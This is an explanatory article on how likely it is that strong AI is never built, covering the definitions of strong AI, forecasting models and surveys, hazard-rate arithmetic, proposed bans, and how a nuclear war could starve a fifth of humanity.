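# Scenarios in which strong AI is never built: mass-casualty disaster and software that proves too hard

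## What would it mean for strong AI never to be built?

Strong AI is a machine that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, from drafting a contract to proving a theorem to picking up an unfamiliar job. Researchers also call it human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). People have been forecasting it since the field began in the 1950s, and nearly all of their forecasts are about when it will arrive, which assumes that it will. But a war or a pandemic could wipe out the industry that would have built it, the software could prove too hard for human engineers, or governments could ban the work and maintain the ban. Non-arrival means that nobody ever builds strong AI, as opposed to building it later than expected.

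How likely that outcome is depends first of all on what would count as an arrival, and definitions differ a good deal.

### What counts as strong AI

Philosophers sometimes use "strong AI" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but forecasters care about what a system can do. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the companion page to a web tool that builds a forecast from its user's estimates, sets a fairly low bar. It defines "human-level AI" as a system that can pursue complex goals in complex environments, work with other minds, take initiative, make plans and apply its experience to problems. The system need not be conscious or funny, or match people in every domain, so one that excelled at brute-force computation but lacked charm would qualify. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked AI researchers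 about a similarly modest target, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, sets a much higher bar. Its "high-level machine intelligence" exists only when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes jobs such as jury service, where being human is the point, and the machines only have to be feasible, not in use. Still, if "every" is taken literally, permanent failure at a single task would mean the milestone is never reached.

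"Transformative AGI" is demanding in a different way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest about AI that could perform "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, interpret this strictly to mean that the systems must already exist and be at work on a large scale, for under $25 an hour, robot bodies included. Under their reading, machines as intelligent as humans that advise governments and write best-selling books and well-cited papers would not qualify if they needed outsized computing resources. Transformative AGI in this sense might never arrive, even if machines as intelligent as people were common.

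Adding a requirement can raise the probability of non-arrival but cannot lower it, since any machine that meets the longer list also meets the shorter one. In their estimates for 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 60% to the invention of the right algorithms and, given that, 40% to a way for machines to learn faster than people do, which makes 24% for both. Requiring running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and enough chips and power (46%) reduces the figure to about 1%. Allowing for possible delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions reduces it to 0.4%. They admit that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a low result, and a reader can dispute every estimate. Price also matters less to whether strong AI is ever built than to whether it is built by 2043. A machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to run, an example from AI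 Impacts, would have centuries in which to get cheaper, but falling prices would not help with a task that no machine can do at any price.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. (Language models wrote most of the text of this RAND Corporation report, and staff checked it.) The report cites a survey in which AI researchers put the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Strong AI, as the opening paragraph defines it, falls somewhere in the middle of this family. The definition doesn't require robots or set a limit on running costs, and it covers only nearly all intellectual tasks, so a machine could fail at one and still qualify. It is therefore a bold claim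 that strong AI will never be built, because a single machine in one laboratory would refute it, even if that machine were ruinously expensive.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, is different from strong AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control in building it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and the limits could move as safeguards improve. A world that kept to such limits could still contain plenty of strong AI. But the line between the two may be hard to maintain in practice because, as AI Impacts points out, a machine at least as good as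 a person at every skill would be far better than a person at many of them.

### Late and never

People who doubt that strong AI is coming may mean that it will never be built, or only that it will come late. In the second case, they may think that nobody will build it by a particular date, such as the end of this century, or that a catastrophe will stop the work for generations before it resumes.

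A prediction that strong AI will arrive late is easily mistaken for a prediction that it will never arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1%, yet they call AGI both possible and likely, and they use the same framework to argue that even transformative AGI is "rather likely by 2100". Temporary setbacks are also easy to confuse with permanent ones. The Uncertain Future mentions disasters that set civilisation back by decades or centuries alongside disasters that eliminate it. For a forecast about 2060 the difference hardly matters, since strong AI fails to appear either way. But if a nuclear war in 2040 ended chip-making for three hundred years, and engineers built strong AI in 2450, the war would only have delayed it.

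"Never" is the strongest of these claims, so it must be the least probable. Any dated forecast sets an upper limit on its probability. Someone who gives strong AI a 90% chance of being built by 2100 can give "never" at most 10%, and probably much less, because part of that 10% covers the chance that strong AI is first built after 2100.

A single working machine would disprove the claim that strong AI will never be built, but no finite wait could prove it, because somebody might still succeed later. A prediction that strong AI will not be built by 2043, by contrast, can be confirmed once that date passes. Short of human extinction, which would leave nobody to record the result, only a proof of impossibility could establish that it never will be built, and such a proof would have to cover every possible design.

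Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare this to crossing a foggy forest in which boulders block some of the paths. An expert who has found every path so far blocked has not shown that the forest is impassable, because one open path is enough. They cite a 1920 *New York Times* editorial whose writer declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. The writer had not thought of expelled propellant. They also warn that a path that looks clear for the first mile may be blocked further on. As an example, they give a long table of missed dates for self-driving cars, beginning with a forecast for 1960.

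### Routes to non-arrival

Strong AI might never be built if a war or an engineered pandemic killed so many people (one threshold is more than a fifth of humanity within a year), or destroyed so much industry and so many institutions, that the survivors couldn't build it and nobody ever regained the ability. The industry needed to build it is far more concentrated than the population. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips come from a single Dutch firm, ASML, which depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, as a group of researchers explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. This concentration makes an interruption easier to imagine, but the interruption might not be permanent, since people who have lost a factory can sometimes build another.

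Even without a catastrophe, strong AI might never be built because of the software. It might be that no program on any computer could do what a human mind does, or that such a program is possible in principle but nobody ever finds it. The Uncertain Future's questionnaire begins by asking users how likely they think it is that human-level AI is possible. Its companion page distinguishes two ways to create it. Programmers could design a mind from a theory of intelligence, or they could copy the brain in software in enough detail that they would not need to understand how the copy worked. The software is out of reach only if both approaches fail permanently.

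Humanity could also ban strong AI, but unlike a disaster or an unsolvable problem, a ban is a choice that people can reverse. On September 23, 2026, two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed one. According to their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw systems that "match or exceed" human cognition across a broad range of tasks, which would include strong AI as well as superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. The day before the proposal, President Trump had told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill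 to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even if the bill passed, a later Congress could repeal the permanent ban, and other countries would have to keep to the same rule. Researchers writing in Mint, who want to halt production of the chips that can train new frontier models, think a worldwide pause could last "a decade or more", but for strong AI never to be built, every later generation would have to renew the decision.

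The routes affect one another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation derails transformative AGI at 30%, and give war the same chance, partly because they expect both dangers to grow as AGI comes closer. A rival power that foresees losing its markets and military standing has a reason to attack. By "derails" they mean only a delay past 2043, but over longer periods too, success with the software could itself bring on a war or a ban. If the software proves hard, that leaves more time for a disaster to strike first.

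### Hazard rates and conditional forecasts

Strong AI will arrive once or not at all, so the probability that it never arrives cannot be a frequency. The Uncertain Future treats such probabilities as betting odds, which people already use implicitly when they act. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb looks for cars but not for falling anvils, because she can judge that cars are likelier without statistics on anvils.

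A hazard rate is the probability that something happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, its chance of staying dry for thirty years is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply the same reasoning to economic depressions. If a severe depression comes once in 200 years, the chance of one within twenty years is about 10%, and if half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, this risk lowers the forecast by 5%.

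If the yearly chance of somebody building strong AI (its hazard rate) never drops below some fixed level, however small, somebody is bound to build it eventually. For strong AI never to be built, the hazard rate must therefore fall quickly towards zero and stay there. Similarly, the chance of finding a lost glove is decent on the first day but poor by the second week, so many lost gloves are never found. If the software is impossible, the hazard rate of strong AI has always been zero. A disaster could cut it to zero within a year, for good or until recovery, and a ban would keep it near zero for as long as the ban lasted.

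The harder strong AI is to build, the more likely it is that a disaster comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and that a disaster which would rule it out forever has a 0.1% chance. The probability that the disaster comes first is then about 0.1 ÷ 3.1, or 3%. If harder software cuts strong AI's yearly chance to 0.3%, that probability rises to about 25%.

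The same arithmetic shows how much a forecaster can learn from waiting. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that strong AI is impossible and, if it is possible, expects it with a hazard rate of 5% a year. After fifty years without success, she should put about 59% on impossibility, and after a hundred years about 95%, with the figure continuing to rise but never reaching 100%.

A conditional forecast is a probability or date that holds only if a stated condition is met. For example, "We'll be there by six if the roads are clear" does not by itself give the overall chance of arriving by six. If that chance is 90% on clear roads and 20% in a jam, and there are jams on three days in ten, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 69%.

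Forecasts of strong AI often assume that science will continue without major disruption, a condition that is easily lost when the forecasts are quoted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before asking when machines would outperform people at every task. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire included the same condition. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that present investment and improvement will continue. They mention that a technical plateau, tight credit, public backlash or regulation could bring a long stagnation, but they don't develop that scenario. A forecast that assumes continued progress may be sound, but it contains no information about whether a disaster will prevent strong AI. To get from it to the probability that strong AI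 is never built, one must also estimate the chance that the condition fails and the chance that AI research then never recovers.

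## How do forecasts allow for strong AI never arriving?

Forecasters rarely publish a probability that strong AI will never be built. They usually publish a date, or a probability for a date. Any chance they give to "never" is part of the remaining probability, or is excluded by a condition such as science continuing without disruption. The Uncertain Future, a web tool, is a useful exception because its users had to put numbers on both impossibility and disaster.

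### How The Uncertain Future works

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the tool mainly in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) argued that the tool was needed because the best-known futurists each told a single story about the future, and even experts tend to put too much confidence in a story they can easily picture. Users of the tool instead assigned probabilities to a range of possibilities for each part of the problem, and the software calculated what the parts implied together. Many users found that the story they had thought most likely carried less than half of their total probability.

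The tool's introduction, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if "brain-boosting methods" speed it up.

Users first estimated the probability that human-level AI is possible in principle, regardless of whether anyone would build it. They then estimated when it would arrive if nothing went badly wrong. For AI that copies the brain, the tool derived a date from their answers about computing power and neuroscience. For AI designed from a theory of intelligence, they entered a best guess and a spread directly. They next estimated the yearly probability of a nuclear war severe enough to set progress towards human-level AI back "decades or centuries". They gave one range for 2010 and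 another for 2070, and the software interpolated between them. They did the same for every other kind of disaster, including engineered plagues, runaway climate change, economic collapse and a world government that restricted technology. Finally, they estimated how much enhanced human intelligence might speed up research.

The model then ran until human-level AI arrived, a catastrophe happened or the year reached 2070. None of these endings means that AI would never arrive. The model did not include recovery, so a nuclear war stopped a run whether it delayed AI research by thirty years or ended it permanently. If a run reached 2070 with neither AI nor a catastrophe, AI might have arrived later or not at all.

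The opening question is the only one that deals with "never" directly, and it covers only impossibility in principle. A user who thinks that some program would produce general intelligence, but that human engineers will never find it, has no good way to enter that belief. The tool used a log-normal curve for most dates, which has a single hump and a long tail into the future. The probabilities under the curve add up to 100%, so once the user grants that human-level AI is possible, the curve implies that it will arrive eventually unless a disaster comes first. The best she can do is put the hump very late.

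### The preset values

Users who knew little about a subject could rely on someone else's view. Each question had a few published opinions beside it, most with a button that loaded the developers' numerical interpretation of that opinion.

The tool's button for the physicist Stephen Hawking loaded a 90% probability that human-level AI is possible in principle. The button for the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no program is sufficient for thinking, loaded 5%, and the button for the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, loaded 1%. The developers translated arguments about thinking and consciousness into these probabilities, but a user might accept Searle's argument and still expect machines to do everything that people can do. Since the tool didn't require human-level AI to be conscious, 5% is probably too low even for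 a committed follower of Searle.

The presets for designed AI also varied widely, with middle dates from about 2020, for the one based on roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, to about 2150, for the one based on John McCarthy, a founder of the field. McCarthy had said that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. The developers' curve for him puts roughly 86% of the probability after 2070, when the model stops.

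The opinions on disasters differed by a factor of up to a thousand. The table gives the middle value of each preset and what it amounts to over the sixty years to 2070.

| Whose view | Kind of disaster | Yearly probability | Over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Hellman, Stanford professor | Nuclear war | 1% | 45% |
| Experts in a survey by Senator Richard Lugar | Nuclear war | 0.75%, falling to 0.5% | 31% |
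| Richard Heinberg, writer on oil depletion | Other | 2%, falling to 0.5% | 48% |
| Martin Rees, astronomer | Other | 0.5% | 26% |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Other | 0.2% | 11% |
| Chris Nelson, chronicler of failed doomsday predictions | Other | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Hellman's 45% comes from compounding his 1% a year over sixty years, since 0.99 to the sixtieth power is about 55%, which leaves 45%. The preset also treated the 1% as uncertain, with a one-in-twenty chance that the true figure was below 0.2% and the same chance that it was above 5%. Averaging over that range raises the 45% to about 48%.

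But Hellman estimated the chance of any nuclear war between major nuclear powers, while the question was about a war that sets AI back by decades or centuries. Anyone who pressed his button assumed that every such war would set AI back that far. If only one in four would, the yearly figure falls to 0.25% and the sixty-year figure to about 14%. The developers seem to have made a similar correction for Lugar's survey. Many experts put the yearly risk of a nuclear terrorist attack at 1% to 5%, and the developers entered less than 1% for the wider war that might follow.

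The presets for other disasters mix very different outcomes. The questionnaire attributed to Rees a 50% chance of human extinction this century, which would be permanent. Heinberg expected the decline of oil to leave surviving humans with more primitive technology and almost no progress towards AI. But the question required only a delay of decades, so a user who loaded one of these values would have learned the chance of an interruption but very little about whether it would last.

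### What the independence assumption does

*A8 Math*, one of the tool's technical pages, explains how the yearly risks combine. Each kind of disaster has a "disaster-proneness", a number that the software draws from a bell curve and keeps for the whole run, so a world that is unexpectedly dangerous in 2010 is still unexpectedly dangerous in 2070. From this number, the software calculates a disaster rate for each year. The chance of at least one disaster by a given year is then 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of the yearly rates up to that year. The software averages this chance over all possible values of disaster-proneness.

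It then adds the nuclear and non-nuclear probabilities and subtracts their product to avoid double-counting cases in which both happen. With the middle values for Hellman and Rees, the sum is 0.453 + 0.260 − 0.118, or about 60% by 2070. This method is correct only if the two kinds of disaster are independent. If they tend to occur together, for example because a world war brings both nuclear strikes and engineered plagues, the combined figure should be lower. It could be as low as 45% if every non-nuclear disaster came with a nuclear war.

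With technology, the same assumption produces an error in the other direction. The Uncertain Future's companion page acknowledges that users' uncertainties are not really independent. For example, if a working copy of a brain must include every neuron, both scanning and computing become harder. Everybody may also have overestimated the general rate of progress, in which case "all the technologies could be slower than you think", and long stagnation is more likely than in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brain copying and designed AI each have a 30% chance of still being unfinished in 2070. The chance that both are unfinished is 9% if they are independent, but 30% if one underlying obstacle holds up both.

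This matters more for "never" than for most forecasts, because "never" requires every approach to fail. The developers also assumed that enhanced human intelligence would speed up AI research but not the risks. Rayhawk and colleagues fairly called the project an early trial with many simplifications. Its outputs are only as good as the numbers users put in, but it still gives a good list of what a forecast should include.

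### A formula for "never"

To give a probability of "never", a model like this must run without an end date and count only disasters from which AI development never recovers. The result then depends on three quantities: p, the probability that the software is feasible, meaning that engineers would eventually write it if nothing stopped them; a, the yearly hazard rate of strong AI arriving if the software is feasible; and c, the yearly hazard rate of a disaster that permanently ends development.

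If the software is infeasible, which has probability 1 − p, strong AI never arrives. If it is feasible, there is a race between arrival and disaster. With constant rates, the chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(a+c)t). The chance that the race lasts that long and the disaster then strikes in the next short interval dt is c·e^(−(a+c)t) dt. Adding this up over all future times gives c/(a+c), which is the chance that the disaster wins. So

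P(never) = (1 − p) + p · c/(a + c)

Suppose that p is 95%. The numbers in the table below are illustrations, not estimates, and each cell gives the resulting probability of "never".

| Yearly chance of a permanent end (c) | Arrival at 5% a year | Arrival at 1% a year | Arrival at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 14% | 53% |
| 1% | 21% | 53% | 91% |

When the disaster rate c is 0.1% a year, cutting the arrival rate a from 5% to 1% a year doubles the probability of "never" from about 7% to 14%. The software is just as likely to be feasible, but slower progress leaves more time for a disaster to happen first. The probability that disaster comes first depends only on the ratio of a to c, which is why 14% and 53% each appear twice. Doubling both rates would bring either outcome sooner without changing its probability.

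The value of c should be the yearly chance of a disaster, which Hellman puts at 1%, multiplied by the share of such disasters that would stop AI development forever. If that share were one in a hundred, c would be 0.01%. With a 5% yearly chance of strong AI arriving, almost all of the chance that it never arrives would then come from the possibility that the software is infeasible.

Uncertainty about the difficulty of the software also raises the probability of "never". Suppose that c is 0.1% and that a is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. Putting the average arrival rate, 2.55%, into the formula gives about 9%. But the correct method is to calculate the probability of "never" for each rate and then average the results, which gives about 30%. Most of that comes from the slow case, in which disaster is as likely as strong AI to come first. A forecaster who uses only a best guess for the speed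 of progress will therefore underestimate the probability of "never", perhaps badly.

Real hazard rates change over time. If researchers try the most promising ideas first and then run out, the rate *a* will fall and "never" will be more likely than the formula gives. If civilisation becomes harder to destroy, the rate *c* will fall and "never" will be less likely.

### Ten factors multiplied together

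Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered software, hardware and disasters together to estimate the probability of transformative AGI, which must be cheap, widely used and able to do physical work. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and repeated the exercise for 2100 to check the method.

| Factor | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The right algorithms | 60% | 85% |
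| Learning faster than people do | 40% | Not applicable |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All factors together | 0.4% | 41% |

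Disasters lower the 2043 forecast much less than software and hardware do. The three factors for war, pandemic and depression (0.70, 0.90 and 0.95) multiply to about 0.60, while the five for software and hardware multiply to about 0.01. Ruling out disasters would raise the forecast from 0.4% to only 0.7%, whereas treating the software and hardware as certain would raise it to 38%.

For the war factor, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a 40% chance of severe war by 2042, assuming the world is on course for transformative AGI. They judge that about three-quarters of such wars would delay it past that date, which gives a 30% chance of a delay caused by war. They were mainly concerned with Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC had its main factories and on which all of the most advanced AI chips depended. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in scored forecasting tournaments,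 had given a 14% chance of conflict there within five years, which works out at 36% over fifteen. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 40% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2035.

They put the yearly risk of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, which killed about 1% of humanity, at around 1%, or 18% by 2043. Many such pandemics might be mild enough, or vaccines quick enough, not to delay strong AI, so they estimated a 5% chance of delay from natural pandemics and another 5% from engineered ones.

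Some events that could delay strong AI are much smaller than a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, could wreck the supply of AI chips for years while killing a tiny fraction of the world's population. That risk is a good reason to doubt a forecast that strong AI will arrive by 2043, but a poor reason to expect that it never will, because chipmakers elsewhere could eventually replace the lost factories.

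Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make much the same distinction in their forecast for 2100. They argue that a war or pandemic could stop development for decades and transformative AGI could still arrive by then. A disaster would prevent it only if it left people durably unable to build the technology or no longer interested in doing so. Their three disaster factors for 2100 multiply to 0.84, which still leaves a 16% chance of such a disaster, or about 0.23% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023. That rate would be too high as a value for c, because it includes interruptions that last until 2100 and then end.

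Their figures also suggest a rough upper limit of 29% for "never". Strong AI needs neither robots nor low running costs, so those conditions can be left out. If bans are left out too, the chance of having strong AI by 2100 is about 71%, which is the chance of finding the algorithms (85%) multiplied by the chance that disasters don't prevent it (84%). The other 29% includes late arrival as well as "never", since someone might find the algorithms in the 22nd century.

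### What critics made of the multiplication

In a long online discussion of the paper, some critics suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a very small overall probability. One pointed out that low running costs and large-scale chip production would tend to occur together, so treating them as independent makes success look too unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and it would have been much lower without that assumption.

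That answers the objection that they simply multiplied probabilities, but it doesn't show that they conditioned each estimate correctly. One critic noted that their 30% for war seems reasonable while advanced chips come from Taiwan, but that in the preceding step the world expands chip production on a huge scale. The forecasters conceded that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today. Another reader doubted that the disasters were separate at all, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War seem to have led to one another. The forecasters thought that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century had been fairly independent.

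Another objection was that if the software and hardware are ready by 2043 only with luck, they will probably be ready just before then, leaving few years for a war to intervene. The forecasters replied that the derailing events come earlier, in a world that would otherwise have succeeded. On this reading, the first half of the calculation gives the chance that development would succeed without disruption, and the second half gives the chance that no disruption derails it.

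One critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, since more computing power can often make up for worse algorithms. The reply was that the other 40% is the chance that researchers will not have found, by 2043, an algorithm that can learn nearly every human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Because that figure covers only twenty years of research, it can't serve as an estimate of 1 − p, the chance that the software is permanently out of reach.

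The same critic objected that wars and slow hardware would delay AGI rather than prevent it. Suppose a train journey has five legs, each as likely to run a few minutes late as a few minutes early. The chance that no leg runs late is 1 in 32, but the train still arrives on time about half the time, because a fast leg can make up for a slow one. The forecasters answered that their factors give the chance that an event doesn't push AGI past 2043, not the chance that the event doesn't happen. The critic thought that a forecaster who lists things that could slow progress should also list things that could speed it up.

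Another participant tried that with three possibilities: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raised the forecast for 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. The forecasters accepted that including these possibilities was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. This exchange weakened the case for the headline figure more than any other, because three modest guesses raised it more than thirtyfold.

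Strong AI stays unbuilt only if every approach fails, in every country and every later century. Multiplying the probabilities of those failures as if they were independent would give "never" a tiny probability. That result would be just as suspect as the 0.4%, because a single deep obstacle could defeat all the approaches at once.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys of AI researchers tend to exclude disasters by design. Grace and colleagues, and Müller and Bostrom a decade earlier, asked about a future in which science continues without disruption. The answers can still reveal doubts about whether the software can be built, if respondents have a way to express them.

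Müller and Bostrom asked researchers by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine able to do most human professions existed, and let them answer "never" to each. Of 170 respondents, two answered "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Those 28 thought the chance of success would never reach 90%, however long researchers kept trying, though they didn't necessarily expect failure. So about one respondent in six gave at least a 10% chance that such a machine would never exist, even if science continued undisrupted. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their average dates, which therefore describe only the people who named a year.

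Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and estimated from their answers a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. To combine the answers, they fitted each person's few numbers with a type of smooth curve that always rises to 100% eventually. If a researcher privately thought there was a 10% chance of this never happening, the fitted curve would have shown them as expecting a long wait.

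Such a survey can be used to estimate the formula's a, because both assume undisrupted science. An even chance of arrival within 24 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 2.9% a year. With p at 95% and c at 0.1%, both still invented figures, the chance of "never" is about 8%, of which 5 points come from infeasible software and 3 from disaster.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, asked its panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

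The remaining 20% covers more than the chance that AGI never arrives. It includes AGI that first appears after 2100, and systems that many people would call AGI but most of the panel would not, perhaps because they still failed at a few occupations. It also includes worlds in which a ban or a disaster stopped the work, temporarily or permanently. The panel's figure does not show how much would be left for "never" without the late arrivals, disputed cases and temporary setbacks. Median dates, such as those on Metaculus, set an even looser upper limit, because "never" could account for any part of the 50% probability that lies beyond the median.

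## How could a fifth of humanity die within a year, and how likely is it?

A fifth of the people alive today is 1.6 to 1.7 billion. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so a disaster on this scale would cause more than 25 years' worth of deaths in a single year. The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use thresholds ranging from ten million deaths to near-extinction, and a disaster that killed 15% of humanity might do almost as much damage to science and industry as one that killed 20%. But a fixed number makes it possible to compare a war with a plague, or a forecast with history.

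No known event has killed close to a fifth of humanity within a year. The figures below are rough, especially for the fourteenth century, because historians have to guess the populations of whole continents in that period.

| Event | Deaths | Share of humanity | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | about 75 million | 19% | 4% |
| Influenza, 1918–1919 | 17 to 50 million | 1% to 3% | 1% to 3% |
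| Second World War, 1939–1945 | about 80 million | 3.5% | 0.6% |

The Black Death killed nearly 20% of humanity, but it took about five years. Some towns lost a third or half of their people within months. To kill a fifth of humanity in one year, a disaster would have to strike almost everywhere at once. A nuclear war could do that by ruining harvests worldwide, and so could a pandemic much deadlier than any in modern times.

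### Nuclear war and famine

The explosions in a nuclear war would probably not kill a fifth of humanity on their own. Climate modellers have studied a war in which 4,400 warheads, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, hit Russia, China, and the United States and its allies. The blasts and fires kill about 360 million people, or 5% of humanity. Russia and the United States have more than enough warheads for such a war. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Russia holds 5,889 and the United States 5,244, out of a world total of about 12,500.

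Most of the deaths would come later, from hunger, many of them in countries that were never bombed. When a city burns fiercely enough, the rising air carries soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight warms the soot and so lifts it higher, above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The land cools, less rain falls, and crops ripen late or die of cold. The cooling lasts about a decade and is worst in the first few years.

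A team led from Rutgers University has estimated how many people would starve. The researchers ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They fed the resulting temperatures, sunlight and rainfall into models of four major crops (maize, wheat, rice and soybeans) and of sea fisheries to work out how many calories each country would have. In their main scenarios, countries stop trading food, and people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country gives 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive, to as many people as it can, and everyone else starves.

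The table gives the results. The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Weapons | Killed directly | Starved by end of Year 2 | Share starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250, larger | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
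| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250, larger still | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | United States–Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

These famine deaths do not all fall within one year. The simulated wars take place on 15 May of Year 1, nineteen and a half months before the end of Year 2. If people died at a steady rate over that time, the 37-million-tonne war would starve 19% of humanity in twelve months, just short of a fifth, while the 47-million-tonne war would starve 23% and the largest war 49%. But people would eat their stored food first, so the deaths would probably be closer together, and some of the smaller wars might also starve a fifth of humanity within a year.

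Harvests would suffer most in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where 27 million tonnes of soot would cut crop production by more than half. India and Pakistan, the countries at war, would lose less than 10% of theirs, although the model leaves out damage from the fighting to their farms, roads and ports.

The death tolls also depend heavily on what the survivors do. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In the largest war, sharing could not save everyone, because crop production would fall by about 90% after three or four years. Governments facing famine would be unlikely to share so generously, but the team's assumption that the food trade would end completely is pessimistic. The team was more optimistic in assuming that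 each country would distribute its food in the way that keeps the most people alive, which few countries at war have managed.

### How much soot would there be?

All of these results start from an assumed quantity of soot, and scientists disagree about whether real wars would produce that much. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the Rutgers estimates with those of Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who predict that burning cities would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Soot that stays low in the atmosphere washes out within days or weeks. If most of the soot stayed low, a nuclear war would still kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, but it would not starve billions.

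The quantity of soot depends on how many cities burn, how much there is to burn in each, how much of that turns into soot, and how much of the soot rises high enough to stay there. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat after such a disaster, lists much the same unknowns and treats 150 million tonnes as only one possible outcome. Because these quantities multiply, modest disagreements about each can produce a very large disagreement about the total. If a city produces half as much soot as the Rutgers team assumes, and half the assumed share of it reaches the upper atmosphere, the total is a quarter of what they assumed. The war with 27 million tonnes would then produce about 7 million, close to the smallest war in the table, and far fewer than a fifth of humanity would starve. The largest war would still produce about 37 million tonnes, enough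 to starve about two billion people.

The dispute therefore matters a great deal for a war between India and Pakistan, but less for one between the United States and Russia. In the Rutgers results, around 25 million tonnes of soot causes a famine that kills a fifth of humanity by the end of Year 2. For the largest war to kill fewer than that, the soot estimate would have to be about six times the true amount. An error that large is possible if Reisner and colleagues are right about both the fires and the smoke.

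The sun warmed smoke from the great forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, and the smoke rose into the upper atmosphere, as the models predict, and stayed there for months. This supports the claim that sunlight lifts smoke, but the fires provide little evidence of how much soot a burning city would make. They sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

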